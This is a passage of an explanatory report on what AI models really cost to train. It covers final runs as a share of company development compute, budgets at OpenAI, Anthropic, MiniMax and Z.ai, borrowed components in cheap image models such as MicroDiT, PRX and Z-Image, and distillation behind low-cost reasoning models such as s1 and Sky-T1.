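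The totals for development compute also have problems. Z.ai's covers only fees for outside computing services and omits hardware the company owns, so the true share for final runs may be below 12.3%. For MiniMax, a separate breakdown by Epoch AI lists $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, almost the same amount Denain and Wu give for twelve months. If the nine-month figure is right and spending was steady, a full year would come to about $189 million and the share for final runs to about 17%.

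The same breakdown puts Z.ai's development compute at $183 million for the first half of 2025, which leaves only $33 million of the $216 million for the previous half-year. Because spending rose so fast, choosing a delay other than one quarter could change the share considerably.

All of these shares are shares of dollars. Final runs' shares of FLOP would be higher, because a dollar spent on experiments buys less computation. Chips often sit idle during experiments while researchers fix errors or prepare the next test, whereas developers plan a final run to keep the chips busy. If utilization in final runs were twice that of all other work, final runs would account for about 18% of OpenAI's development FLOP and 37% of MiniMax's.

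Despite these problems, the main finding that final runs account for less than half of development compute is fairly safe. Final runs would have to cost more than twice the estimate at MiniMax, four times at Z.ai and five times at OpenAI to reach half. The exact percentages and the differences between the three companies are less reliable.

### Why a model has no single true cost

If final runs account for 9.6% to 22.6% of spending on development compute, each dollar spent on a final run corresponds to $4.40 to $10.40 of development compute in total. If these shares apply to DeepSeek-V3, its development compute would have cost $25 million to $58 million. Lambert's estimate is $17 million to $28 million with the final run included, but the only experiments it counts are those for pre-training.

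Both ranges are reasonable guides to scale, but neither can be exact because experiments usually serve more than one model. For example, DeepSeek developed multi-head latent attention, a technique that reduces the memory a model needs while it processes long texts. According to Patel and colleagues, this took a team several months and many GPU-hours. DeepSeek first used the technique in V2, released in May 2024, and then again in V3. An accountant could charge all of the development cost to V2, which would make V3 cheaper, or split it between the two. If later models also use the technique, the cost has to be split again, which reduces V3's share years after its release.

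The costs of V3 and R1 are even harder to separate. DeepSeek used an early R1 model to generate training data for V3, then built the released R1 on top of V3, so each model's development includes part of the other's. The costs of failed experiments and unreleased models are also hard to assign because this work was not part of any product, though researchers may have learned from it what to avoid.

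The cost of research that serves several models is what accountants call a joint cost. A sheep farmer knows what it costs to keep the flock, but any way of dividing that cost between wool and meat is a convention. The best convention depends on the purpose. A developer deciding whether to train one more model needs the extra cost of that model, which is the final run and any experiments done only for it. To set prices that keep the company in business, the developer has to spread the cost of all its research over its products. An investor who wants to fund a rival from nothing needs the total cost.

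Denain and Wu avoid having to assign experiments to particular models by comparing totals for a whole company over a period. The same approach would work for other developers that publish their spending on development compute.

### The first developer and the followers

If most of the money for developing a model goes to finding out what works, a competitor that already knows can save much of it. OpenAI's final runs in 2024 used about a tenth of its development compute, so a rival with a perfect recipe could in principle have repeated them for about a tenth of the development cost.

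Followers learn from published papers and from rumors that staff exchange. They can also train on text that a leading model has written, or study the model's behavior for clues about its design. Even knowing that something is possible helps a company judge which projects are worth the risk. Lambert expected many teams to build models like OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model, for a tenth of what OpenAI had spent.

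DeepSeek published V3's design and trained parameters but not the training data or full code. Lambert argues that the $5.6 million figure would be accurate for other developers if they had those too. Without them, they have to reconstruct what is missing, often by hiring expensive people who have solved the same problems before.

Denain and Wu tested the idea that followers save on experiments. If it is right, companies behind the frontier should use a larger share of their development compute for final runs. MiniMax's 22.6% fits the prediction. Anthropic has also accused MiniMax of large-scale distillation, the training of one model on the outputs of another, which would be a way to learn from a leader. It counted more than 13 million exchanges with Claude. But Z.ai's 12.3% is close to OpenAI's 9.6%, and so is MiniMax's share when Hailuo is left out. Denain and Wu consider three companies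 too few to settle the question.

Followers may save on experiments, but they still run them. Both Chinese companies used more than three quarters of their development compute for work other than final runs, even though they had far less money than OpenAI and strong reasons to copy what worked. The cost of a final run alone therefore probably underestimates what a follower pays to develop a model.

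### What whole companies spend

Company accounts show how far total spending is from the cost of any one run. Epoch AI divides the expenses of three developers as follows:

| Expense | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, January to September 2025 | Z.ai, January to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development compute | $4.1 billion | $142 million | $183 million |
| Computing to serve users | $2.7 billion | $38 million | $9 million |
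| Staff | part of "other" | $48 million | $72 million |
| Other | $2.9 billion | $86 million | $48 million |
| Total | $9.7 billion | $314 million | $312 million |

The Anthropic column is less reliable than the other two because it comes from press reports about the company's projections. At MiniMax and Z.ai, staff cost between a third and two fifths as much as development compute. Some of those employees worked in sales or administration, so the development budget, excluding any spending on data, was probably less than 40% above the cost of development compute.

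Anthropic spent $433 million on computing and infrastructure in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI. It spent more than 20 times as much in the third quarter of 2026 alone. That quarter's spending also exceeded the $8.945 billion total for the first half of the year, reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). It was 382% higher than in the same quarter a year earlier, according to MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026).

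Part of the increase is due to higher prices rather than more computing, since $5 billion of the third-quarter total came from Anthropic's more expensive short-term agreements. According to Nolan, the company expects to replace them with cheaper capacity as its dedicated data centers open.

Anthropic has also signed agreements that commit it to about $895 billion of future spending on computing and infrastructure. MarketWatch reports that about half is due by the end of 2030 and that payments continue until 2045. The total is even harder to compare with the cost of one run than a year's spending is, because it includes spending on models that nobody has designed yet and on serving their users.

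OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on computing in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI. That implies a 2025 budget of about $17 billion. OpenAI divided this about evenly between development and serving users, so around $8 billion went to development.

OpenAI spent $34 billion in 2025, against revenue of $13 billion, Stan reports in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO* (2026). About $19 billion of that went to research and development, according to *上市前夕“负重”狂奔！OpenAI去年支出高达340亿美元* (2026) by the Chinese financial news service Cailian Press (财联社). If the categories match, more than half of OpenAI's research budget paid for things other than computing, such as employees' salaries and stock. That would be a much larger portion than at MiniMax or Z.ai.

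Even expensive final runs take up little of a leading company's computing capacity. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used chips equivalent to 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. If all of them could work on one job, they would provide the GPU-hours used for DeepSeek-V3's run in less than two hours. Grok 4's run, the most expensive with a public estimate, would take about six days.

If OpenAI spends half of its $50 billion on development in 2026, and a tenth of that half on final runs as in 2024, its final runs for the year will cost about $2.5 billion in total. Both shares are assumptions, and OpenAI would split the money among several models, but the total could include a billion-dollar run, which public estimates do not yet show.

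## Low-budget image models and the parts they borrow

Image models have some of the lowest reported training costs. The 24-hour PRX run from the first section cost about $1,500, and researchers at Sony AI and the University of California, Riverside, trained an image model for $1,890. Like DeepSeek's $5.6 million, both figures cover one run and leave out the experiments before it. An image model also usually consists of several networks. A low-budget developer may train only one and download the rest, and these two figures leave out the cost of training the downloaded networks.

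### What "trained from scratch" covers

A network called a text encoder turns the user's prompt into lists of numbers that guide the image generator. If the generator works on compressed images, another network, the image compressor, converts between these and ordinary pixels.

Other networks may be used only during training. A captioning model can write captions for pictures that lack good ones. A teacher network, already trained to recognize what is in a picture, can give the generator extra guidance. Existing image generators can also supply training pictures.

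Developers of low-budget image models generally use "trained from scratch" to mean that the generator's parameters started at random values. The phrase does not cover the text encoder, compressor, teacher models, captions or source of the pictures. The table shows where these parts came from in three models: MicroDiT from the Sony AI group, PRX from the French photo-editing company Photoroom, and Z-Image from Alibaba.

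| Part | MicroDiT | PRX, 24-hour run | Z-Image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator | From scratch | From scratch | From scratch |
| Text encoder | CLIP model from Apple | Qwen3-VL from Alibaba, in the released model | Qwen3-4B from Alibaba |
| Image compressor | From Stable Diffusion XL | None | From FLUX |
| Teacher networks | None | DINO models and a perceptual network | None for basic image generation |
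| Training pictures | 22 million real, 15 million generated | Three public sets of generated pictures | Real pictures, plus some generated pairs for editing |
| Captions | Partly from an existing model, LLaVA | Rewritten for at least one set | From Alibaba's own captioning model |

### How deferred masking works

*Stretching Each Dollar* (Sehwag, Kong and colleagues, 2024) describes the training of MicroDiT, whose generator is a transformer with 1.16 billion parameters and mixture-of-experts layers. The transformer divides each compressed image into patches, and the computation it needs grows with the number of patches. Sehwag and colleagues therefore remove most of the patches during training, which is called masking.

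Simple, or naive, masking discards patches before the network sees them. Each patch describes only its own part of the picture, so if 75% are gone, the network has to learn from the remaining quarter with no information about the rest. Deferred masking adds a step. For a picture of 256 by 256 pixels, it works as follows:

1. The compressor turns the picture into a grid of 32 by 32 points. The program adds noise and cuts the grid into 256 patches of 2 by 2 points.
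2. A small transformer called the patch-mixer processes all 256 patches and passes information between them. It has about 13% as many parameters as the main network.
3. The program discards 192 patches at random and keeps 64, each of which now carries some information about the whole picture.
4. The main network processes the 64 patches and estimates what they looked like without noise. The loss counts only these patches.

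The trained model processes every patch when it makes a picture. Sehwag and colleagues ended each stage of training with a shorter period without masking, in case masking had caused faults in the pictures.

They first tested the method on a small network, with 1.3 million pictures of ten kinds of object. They measured image quality with FID (explained below), where lower is better. With 75% masking, they report 16.5 for naive masking and 5.03 for deferred masking, compared with 3.79 for no masking. One of the paper's tables lists the 5.03 under a variant of FID and gives 8.82 for ordinary FID. Deferred masking scores much better than naive masking whichever figure is used.

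Deferred masking's advantage over training a smaller network is much less clear. Sehwag and colleagues compared the two using the same amount of computing. Deferred masking had the better FID at 75% masking (6.96 against 7.09 for a smaller network without masking), but the smaller network did better at 50% (6.60 against 6.74) and 87.5% (7.52 against 8.35). Deferred masking matched captions slightly better in all three cases. A developer without the new method could therefore have saved about as much computing by shrinking the network, with only a small loss of quality. These tests used a tiny model and a narrow set of pictures, so the difference may not be the same at full size.

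### Where the $1,890 comes from

Sehwag and colleagues trained the full model in four phases on one machine with eight H100 chips. They priced the machine at $30 an hour, or $720 a day.

| Picture size | Patches discarded | Training steps | Training compute (FLOP) | Days | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 × 256 | 75% | 250,000 | 1.47 × 10²⁰ | 1.11 | $800 |
| 256 × 256 | None | 30,000 | 0.45 × 10²⁰ | 0.38 | $271 |
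| 512 × 512 | 75% | 50,000 | 1.18 × 10²⁰ | 0.88 | $630 |
| 512 × 512 | None | 5,000 | 0.35 × 10²⁰ | 0.26 | $189 |
| Total | | 335,000 | 3.45 × 10²⁰ | 2.63 | $1,890 |

Training took eight H100s 2.63 days, or about 505 GPU-hours. Each step used 2,048 images, and the model processed about 690 million in total, so it trained on most of its 37 million images many times. The run achieved about 19% of the H100's 16-bit speed, below the 30–50% typical of large runs, so the low cost did not come from unusually efficient use of the chips.

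The $30 an hour is partly an assumption. The supplement to *Stretching Each Dollar* uses $1.50 per hour for the older A100 chip, a common estimate at the time. The H100 trained the model 2.5 times as fast, so Sehwag and colleagues assumed it cost 2.5 times as much, or $3.75 per hour. At $2 per GPU-hour, the price Photoroom used for PRX, the same run would have cost about $1,010.

The table also allows a rough estimate of what masking saved. A step without masking cost about three times as much as a step with it. Masking removed three quarters of the patches, but the patch-mixer still had to process all of them, which is partly why masked steps were not four times cheaper. If every step had been unmasked, the run would have cost about $4,600, or about 2.4 times as much as it did.

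### The claimed savings and their baselines

Sehwag and colleagues report that MicroDiT cost 118 times less to train than "stable diffusion models" and 14 times less than the best earlier low-cost method. The first comparison is with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an open-weight model from 2022, and the second is with PixArt-α, a 2023 model that cost $28,400 to train. The table gives training time on a machine with eight A100 chips and scores on FID and GenEval. GenEval tests whether a model draws the right objects in the right numbers, colors and positions, and a higher score is better.

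| Model | Training time, in days | FID | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 781 | 11.18 | 0.43 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 1,042 | 9.12 | 0.50 |
| PixArt-α | 94 | 7.32 | 0.48 |
| MicroDiT | 6.6 | 12.66 | 0.46 |

Dividing 781 by 6.6 gives the factor of 118, and dividing 94 by 6.6 gives 14. The training times are for the same type of chip, so comparing them is fairer than comparing dollar figures from different years. But the models are not equally good. MicroDiT has the worst FID of the four, and only Stable Diffusion 1.5 has a lower GenEval score.

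Unlike MicroDiT, PixArt-α also trained on pictures larger than 512 by 512 pixels. Stopping at that size would have cut its training time to 85 days and reduced the factor from 14 to 13. PixArt-α also had an advantage, since 10 million of its 25 million training pictures came from a private, high-quality collection.

Stable Diffusion is an easy baseline to beat because its developers trained it before many efficiency techniques were common. The 200,000 A100-hours used to train Stable Diffusion 2.1 would cost $300,000 at $1.50 per hour. Sehwag and colleagues cite an earlier project that used standard techniques to train a Stable Diffusion 2 model for less than $50,000. MicroDiT was at most 26 times cheaper than that project.

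### What the $1,890 leaves out

Before training began, Sehwag and colleagues ran all the captions through the text encoder and all the pictures through the compressor, and stored the results. They left this work out of the $1,890 because they could reuse the results in later runs. Including the captions would have added less than $10, since one H100 encodes a million captions in 3 minutes and 20 seconds, or all 37 million in about two hours. They give no similar figure for compressing the pictures.

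The borrowed networks would have cost far more to create. Apple had already trained the text encoder, a CLIP model, which learns to match pictures with their captions. The compressor, which Stability AI trained for Stable Diffusion XL, describes a picture with 48 times fewer numbers than its pixels need, so the generator is much cheaper to train. The 11.1 million photographs in one dataset had no captions, so LLaVA, a model that can describe pictures, wrote them.

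The training pictures also include about 15 million made by other generators, 4.2 million by Midjourney and 10.7 million mostly by Stable Diffusion. MicroDiT was 118 times cheaper than Stable Diffusion models, but it learned partly from their output. The generated pictures were free to download, but somebody had paid to make them. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* lists a price of $3.90 per thousand pictures for Stable Diffusion 2.1. At that price, 10.7 million pictures would cost about $42,000, or 22 times as much as training MicroDiT.

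Sehwag and colleagues also trained a version of MicroDiT at the same computing cost on 490 million generated pictures and no real ones. It scored 0.52 on GenEval, higher than both the earlier version's 0.46 and the score of Stable Diffusion 2.1. The computing cost excludes the pictures, which would have cost about $1.9 million at $3.90 per thousand.

The $1,890 also excludes experiments. The paper and its supplement describe five full-size runs: the main model, one trained only on real pictures, one only on generated pictures, one with a different compressor and one without mixture-of-experts layers. At about $1,890 each, they would cost around $9,500. The group also trained many small models to choose its settings, and a typical one took about 3 hours and 20 minutes, or $100 at the same price. Computing for the whole project therefore cost at least five times the headline figure, though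 the project was still cheap by the standards of the field.

### Why a good FID does not establish equal quality

FID stands for Fréchet inception distance. It measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. To test MicroDiT, Sehwag and colleagues took 30,000 photographs and their captions from a public collection called COCO and generated one picture for each caption. Inception-v3, a network trained to recognize objects, then turned every picture into a list of numbers called features. The calculation uses the average of each set's features and their covariance, which describes how much the features vary and how they vary together:

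FID = |μ₁ − μ₂|² + trace(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the averages for the real and generated pictures, and Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the covariances. The first term grows as the averages move apart, and the second grows as the patterns of variation differ more. FID is zero if the averages and covariances both match exactly.

FID compares whole sets of images, so it does not check whether any one picture matches its caption. A model that generated buses for horse captions and horses for bus captions could get the same score as a model that generated both correctly. Two sets can also have the same averages and covariances but differ in other ways. Because Inception-v3 was trained to recognize objects, its features may barely change when a hand has six fingers or the lettering on a sign is nonsense.

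Sehwag and colleagues ran into this problem when they compared a model trained on the 22 million real pictures with one trained on all 37 million. The two had almost the same FID, 12.72 and 12.66, and the same GenEval score, 0.46. But the group found the pictures from the model trained on all the data much better. The model trained only on real pictures often drew the wrong object or invented details.

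To measure the difference, they showed OpenAI's GPT-4o pairs of pictures in random order and asked which was better. On a set of prompts called PartiPrompts, it chose the mixed-data model's picture in 63% of comparisons and the real-data model's in 21%. On a second set, DrawBench, the figures were 40% and 21%. GPT-4o is a stand-in for human judges, and its choices may be biased toward the polished look of generated pictures. But its choices match the group's own impression, and they show that two models with the same FID can produce noticeably different pictures.

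A low FID is still useful evidence that a training method works, especially when the models being compared are otherwise similar, but it does not establish that a cheap model is as good as an expensive one. MicroDiT has weaknesses that its FID does not show. On GenEval, it scored 0.97 for drawing a single object, but only 0.33 for counting and 0.09 for placing objects in the right position. Sehwag and colleagues also report that it failed to draw even simple words.

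### Photoroom's 24-hour run

PRX's reported cost of $1,500 is lower than MicroDiT's because Photoroom assumed a price of $2 per GPU-hour instead of $3.75. PRX took more computing to train. Its run lasted 768 GPU-hours, 1.5 times as many as MicroDiT's, and used the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. In *PRX Pixel*, a page about the model, Photoroom also thanks NVIDIA for access to the chips, so the $1,500 may not be what the company paid.

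The PRX run used a method similar to masking. Half of the patches skip most of the transformer's layers and rejoin the others near the end, which reduces computation without discarding any part of the picture. PRX works directly on pixels, so it doesn't need a borrowed compressor as MicroDiT does. But according to the write-up on Hugging Face, all its training pictures came from three public collections of generated images. It also relied on teacher networks.

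The main teacher was DINOv3, one of Meta's DINO networks, which learn to describe the contents of pictures without labels. The teacher takes a clean training picture and produces a list of numbers for each patch. The generator receives a noisy version of the same picture, and an extra term in the loss gets smaller as its internal description of each patch gets closer to the teacher's. The generator can then learn to represent what pictures contain from a network already trained to do so, instead of from scratch while also learning to remove noise. Training also used a DINO model and a second existing network to compare the generator's finished estimate with the original picture, and increased the loss when the two looked different.

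Before the run, Photoroom measured how much some borrowed parts helped. *Training Design for Text-to-Image Models* (Photoroom, 2026) reports tests of 100,000 steps each on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. The standard setup already borrowed a text encoder and a compressor, as well as a million pictures from Midjourney.

| Setup | FID | Training speed (batches per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 18.2 | 3.95 |
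| With DINOv2 as a teacher | 16.6 | 3.66 |
| With DINOv3 as a teacher | 14.6 | 3.46 |
| With the compressor from FLUX.2 | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| With the REPA-E compressor and a teacher | 12.1 | 3.39 |

The newer DINO model helped more than the older one, and changing the compressor helped most. These gains are for an equal number of steps, so part of them came from extra computing. Steps with the FLUX.2 compressor, for example, took more than twice as long. The last two setups also show the limits of FID. Both scored 12.1, but on another measure of the distance between real and generated pictures, where lower is better, one scored 0.09 and the other 0.26.

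Photoroom attributes the flaws in the PRX pictures to too little training and too narrow a range of training images, and expects more training and more varied images to reduce them. That is plausible, but the 24-hour run cannot confirm it.

The $1,500 run was an experiment in the sense used in the previous section. Photoroom used it to check that a combination of techniques worked before paying for longer training. The PRX model that people can download has about 7 billion parameters and, Photoroom states, "was trained separately". The price is a fair guide to the cost of such a test, but it is not the cost of the released model.

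### Z-Image and the next level of spending

Z-Image cost about 400 times as much as the PRX run, but it competes with commercial products. *Z-Image* (2025), by Alibaba's Z-Image Team, reports that training the 6-billion-parameter model took 314,000 H800 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that comes to $628,000, which the team rounds to $630,000.

| Stage | GPU-hours | Cost | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
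| Low-resolution pre-training | 147,500 | $295,000 | Objects, styles and written characters, from pictures of 256 × 256 pixels |
| General pre-training | 142,500 | $285,000 | Larger pictures of any shape, and how one picture relates to another |
| Post-training | 24,000 | $48,000 | Consistent quality, human preferences and faster generation |

Pre-training used 92% of the GPU-hours. Post-training included reinforcement learning and produced a fast version called Z-Image-Turbo. The original needs about 100 passes through the network to make a picture, and the team trained Turbo to get a similar result in eight. This is a form of distillation with the developer's own model as the teacher.

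The team presents Z-Image as proof that a developer can build a leading model on real pictures without learning from the output of other models. This is broadly right for ordinary image generation, and the team trained a program to remove generated pictures from its data. But for picture editing, the team used specialized models to create many of the before-and-after examples.

Z-Image also depends on existing networks. Its text encoder, Qwen3-4B, is a language model that Alibaba had already trained for other purposes. Its compressor comes from Black Forest Labs' FLUX. Both stayed fixed while the generator trained. The editing version uses a third existing network to interpret the original picture.

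Another large existing model rewrites users' prompts. The team explains that a generator with 6 billion parameters has limited world knowledge and reasoning ability, so this "prompt enhancer" fills in what is missing. In one example, the enhancer identifies map coordinates in the prompt as West Lake in Hangzhou, China, and describes the scene for the generator to draw. Some of the skill users see therefore comes from a model whose training cost is not included in the $628,000.

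The three stages in the table also leave out parts that Alibaba built itself, including the captioning model, programs that score picture quality, and a system in which people correct captions and ratings. The training data came partly from large internal collections of copyrighted pictures. Some of this work was cheap. Finding duplicates among a billion pictures takes eight H800s about eight hours, or roughly $130 at the same price. Human labeling and access to the pictures probably cost much more, and a newcomer could not download them as it could a compressor.

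### How Z-Image ranks against proprietary models

The Z-Image Team entered Turbo in Alibaba AI Arena, where people compare two pictures made from the same prompt and choose the better one. On November 26, 2025, Turbo ranked fourth of nine models, behind two from Google and one from ByteDance, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT Image 1. The arena ranks models by Elo rating, and the gap between two ratings predicts how often one model will beat the other. Turbo's rating was 1025 and the leader's was 1048, each with a margin of error of about 16 points, so the order near the top is uncertain.

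The team calls the site independent, although Alibaba runs it. Artificial Analysis, which has no such connection, also ranks models by Elo ratings. It places Turbo sixth among the same nine models, with GPT Image 1 and ByteDance's older Seedream 3.0 also ahead of it. Turbo still rates above two proprietary models and Alibaba's Qwen-Image, which has 20 billion parameters.

The two sources' results differ more for FLUX.2 [dev], an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters. In the team's own study of 222 examples, judges preferred Z-Image in 46% and FLUX.2 in 13%, with the rest tied. Artificial Analysis rates FLUX.2 at 1000 and Turbo at 941, which implies people would choose Turbo about 42% of the time. The larger public ranking is the better guide, because a developer that runs its own test also chooses the prompts. On that evidence, about $630,000 of chip time was enough in 2025 to match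 or beat some commercial image models, but not the best ones.

### Open and closed image models in late 2026

By late 2026, the leading models had moved further ahead. The Artificial Analysis ranking covers 165 models, the newest from September 2026. These are some of its ratings:

| Model | Released | Weights | Rank | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst (OpenAI) | September 2026 | Closed | 1 | 1195 |
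| Nano Banana Pro (Google) | November 2025 | Closed | 11 | 1100 |
| Qwen-Image-2.1 (Alibaba) | September 2026 | Open | 18 | 1035 |
| Seedream 4.0 (ByteDance) | September 2025 | Closed | 21 | 1028 |
| Z-Image-Turbo (Alibaba) | December 2025 | Open | 80 | 941 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 (Stability AI) | December 2022 | Open | 162 | 548 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (Stability AI) | October 2022 | Open | 165 | 455 |

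All 17 models ranked above Qwen-Image-2.1 are closed. On the usual Elo scale, people would prefer Qwen-Image-2.1's picture to the top model's about 28% of the time, and would prefer Z-Image-Turbo's to the top model's about 19% of the time. Qwen-Image-2.1 is roughly level with the best closed models of September 2025.

Arena (2026), a site with its own ranking by public vote, has similar results. On November 29, closed models held the top 15 places in its art category. Qwen-Image-2.1 was again the best open model, with a score about 200 points below the leader's 1,422, or 86% of it. With that gap, people would choose the open model over the leader roughly a quarter of the time.

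Artificial Analysis does not rank MicroDiT or PRX, so there is no direct measure of how far they trail the leading models. It ranks Stable Diffusion 1.5, which cost 118 times as much to train as MicroDiT, last. MicroDiT scores 0.46 on GenEval, close to Stable Diffusion 1.5's 0.43 and far below Z-Image's 0.84. About $2,000 in 2024 could therefore roughly reproduce the image quality of 2022, with the help of parts and images that others had made in between.

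### Method, hardware and inherited work

MicroDiT's training run cost 1/118 as much as Stable Diffusion 1.5's and 1/14 as much as PixArt-α's. Masking, the part of this saving that is easiest to measure, accounts for a factor of about 2.4. Mixture-of-experts layers improved the model, lowering FID from 13.7 to 12.7 in an otherwise identical run, but did not reduce its cost.

Both factors compare training times on the same chip, so cheaper hardware doesn't affect either one. It lowers only the price in dollars, which is why PRX appears to be cheaper than MicroDiT.

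After accounting for masking, a factor of about 49 remains between MicroDiT and Stable Diffusion 1.5, and about 6 between MicroDiT and PixArt-α. Some of this reflects lower quality, because MicroDiT trained for less time and has a worse FID than either. The rest comes from better network design, better captions, a stronger text encoder and compressor, and training images made by other generators. Sehwag and colleagues did not test each of these separately at full size, so the share due to each is unknown.

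Even with more tests, it would sometimes be unclear how much of a saving to credit to borrowed parts. Learning from a teacher such as DINOv3 is a training method, but it requires a teacher that somebody has already trained, so the saving could be credited to either. A compressor saves computing in every run that uses it, so its own cost has to be split among all of them, like the cost of shared research at DeepSeek. Z-Image's total saving can't be calculated, because most of its closed competitors have not published their training costs.

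## Low-budget language models: fine-tuning, distillation and narrow benchmarks

Low-budget language models usually depend on earlier work even more than low-budget image models do. The MicroDiT and PRX developers at least trained the image generator itself from scratch. Most developers who report a strong language model for a few hundred or a few thousand dollars start with an existing one and train it a little more. They report an incremental cost, which covers one further training stage but not the model they started with.

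### s1 and its 26-minute training run

*s1* (Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the cheapest examples. The researchers turned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an Alibaba model with 32 billion parameters, into a reasoning model, which writes out a long chain of thought before it answers. They fine-tuned it on 1,000 questions, each with a chain of reasoning and an answer from Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Fine-tuning took 26 minutes on 16 H100 chips, or about 7 GPU-hours.

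At $2 per GPU-hour, the s1 run cost $14. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) gives an H100 rental price of $2.49 per hour for April 2026, at which the run would cost $17. The usual figure of "under $50" is correct at any price below about $7 per GPU-hour.

Muennighoff and colleagues tested s1 on three benchmarks that appear in many low-budget claims. AIME is an American high-school mathematics competition with 30 problems a year. MATH-500 has 500 competition problems, many of them easier than AIME's. GPQA Diamond has 198 graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs in the relevant field scored 69.7% on it.

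| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model | 26.7 | 84.0 | 49.0 |
| s1, without budget forcing | 50.0 | 92.6 | 56.6 |
| s1, with budget forcing | 56.7 | 93.0 | 59.6 |
| OpenAI's o1-preview | 44.6 | 85.5 | 73.3 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 74.4 | 94.8 | 77.3 |

Budget forcing makes the model reason for longer. When the model is about to stop, the program blocks the marker that ends the reasoning and adds the word "Wait", which often leads the model to check its work. The method needs no training, but it makes each answer more expensive to produce.

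The s1 paper reports that s1 beat o1-preview by up to 27% on competition mathematics. This is a relative difference; on AIME, the gap was 12 percentage points, or about four of the 30 problems. On GPQA, s1 scored 14 points lower than o1-preview.

The 7 GPU-hours leave out the work of choosing the questions. The group collected 59,029 questions and had Gemini answer them all. They ran two Qwen models on the questions to find and remove the easy ones, and used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade the attempts and sort questions by topic. This selection mattered, since a model trained on 1,000 randomly chosen questions scored only 36.7 on AIME. They also trained a model on all 59,000 examples to check whether more data would help, which took 394 GPU-hours, 56 times as many as the 7 GPU-hour run.

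The starting model cost far more. By the usual formula, pre-training a model with 32 billion parameters takes about 1.9 × 10²³ FLOP per trillion tokens. At 35% utilization on H100s, that is about 154,000 GPU-hours, or $308,000 at $2 per GPU-hour. Muennighoff and colleagues say the model was pre-trained on trillions of tokens, so it probably cost millions of dollars to train. Google has not published the cost of training Gemini, the teacher model.

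### Sky-T1 and DeepSeek-R1

NovaSky, a group at the University of California, Berkeley, had started from the same Qwen model a few weeks earlier. Its *Sky-T1* (January 2025) is subtitled "Train your own O1 preview model within $450". Training on 17,000 examples took 19 hours on eight H100s, or 152 GPU-hours at about $3 each. Sky-T1 scored higher than o1-preview on AIME 2024 (43.3 to 40.0) but well below it on GPQA Diamond (56.8 to 75.2).

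Sky-T1 was trained on reasoning from QwQ-32B-Preview, another Alibaba model of the same size, which OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rewrote into a tidier format. QwQ scored 50.0 on AIME, higher than Sky-T1, and anyone could already download it. Spending $450 therefore did not produce a level of mathematical ability that was new to the public. The project was valuable mainly because NovaSky published the data and code, so others could repeat and improve the process.

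NovaSky lists an AIME 2024 score of 16.7 for Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, the starting model for both groups, while Muennighoff and colleagues list 26.7. The gap is three problems and probably comes from differences in prompts and settings. So a claim that depends on a lead of one or two AIME problems deserves little weight.

The incremental cost of DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 is much higher, at $294,000. People often describe this as the price of one reinforcement learning stage on top of V3. The cost table in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) divides it into three parts, all priced at $2 per H800-hour:

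| Item | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero, an experimental model trained by reinforcement learning alone | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| Creating the fine-tuning data | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1 itself | 41,000 | $82,000 |
| Total | 147,000 | $294,000 |

Even an incremental cost therefore depends on what counts as part of the stage. Without R1-Zero, the figure would be $92,000. Neither figure includes V3, whose reported run took 19 times as many GPU-hours as all three items together. DeepSeek also left out preliminary tests on a 30-billion-parameter model and failed attempts to improve the AIME scores of 7-billion- and 16-billion-parameter models through reinforcement learning.

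### How distillation works

Both s1 and Sky-T1 came from distillation, with an existing model as the teacher and the new one as the student. In the original form of the technique, the student learns to match the probabilities the teacher assigns to every possible next token. Most low-budget projects use only the teacher's text, which they can get from any model that answers questions. DeepSeek distilled R1 into six smaller models in this way:

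1. Researchers collect questions, preferably ones with answers that a program can check.
2. The teacher writes several responses to each question, including its reasoning.
3. A program or another model discards wrong answers, along with reasoning that mixes languages or is hard to read.
4. The student trains on the remaining text by supervised fine-tuning.

DeepSeek's training set had about 800,000 examples. About 600,000 were reasoning problems, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and translation. The examples averaged 5,355 tokens each and totaled 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained each student model on the full set two or three times.

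DeepSeek's cost table does not include training the students, but the usual formula gives a rough estimate. Training a student with 32 billion parameters for three passes over the data takes about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOP. At 35% utilization, that is about 2,000 GPU-hours, or $4,000. A student with 1.5 billion parameters would cost less than $200. Creating the data took $10,000 of computing, more than training either student, but the same data could be used for all six.

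Distillation is cheap partly because text from a teacher model contains so much information. In reinforcement learning, a response thousands of tokens long may receive a single score, whereas in distillation the student model learns to predict every token. DeepSeek compared the two methods on the same 32-billion-parameter base model. It trained one version on R1's 800,000 examples and the other by reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, with 512 of the model's own responses in each step, or over 5 million in total. The distilled version scored 72.6 on AIME 2024, compared with 47.0 for the other, and also did better on MATH-500, GPQA Diamond and a programming test.

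The teacher model is also easy to change. The s1 group trained its later s1.1 models on R1's reasoning instead of Gemini's, according to *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning LLMs* (2026).

### What smaller students lose

DeepSeek's students also show how ability falls with size. These are the scores of R1 and the four students based on Qwen2.5:

| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
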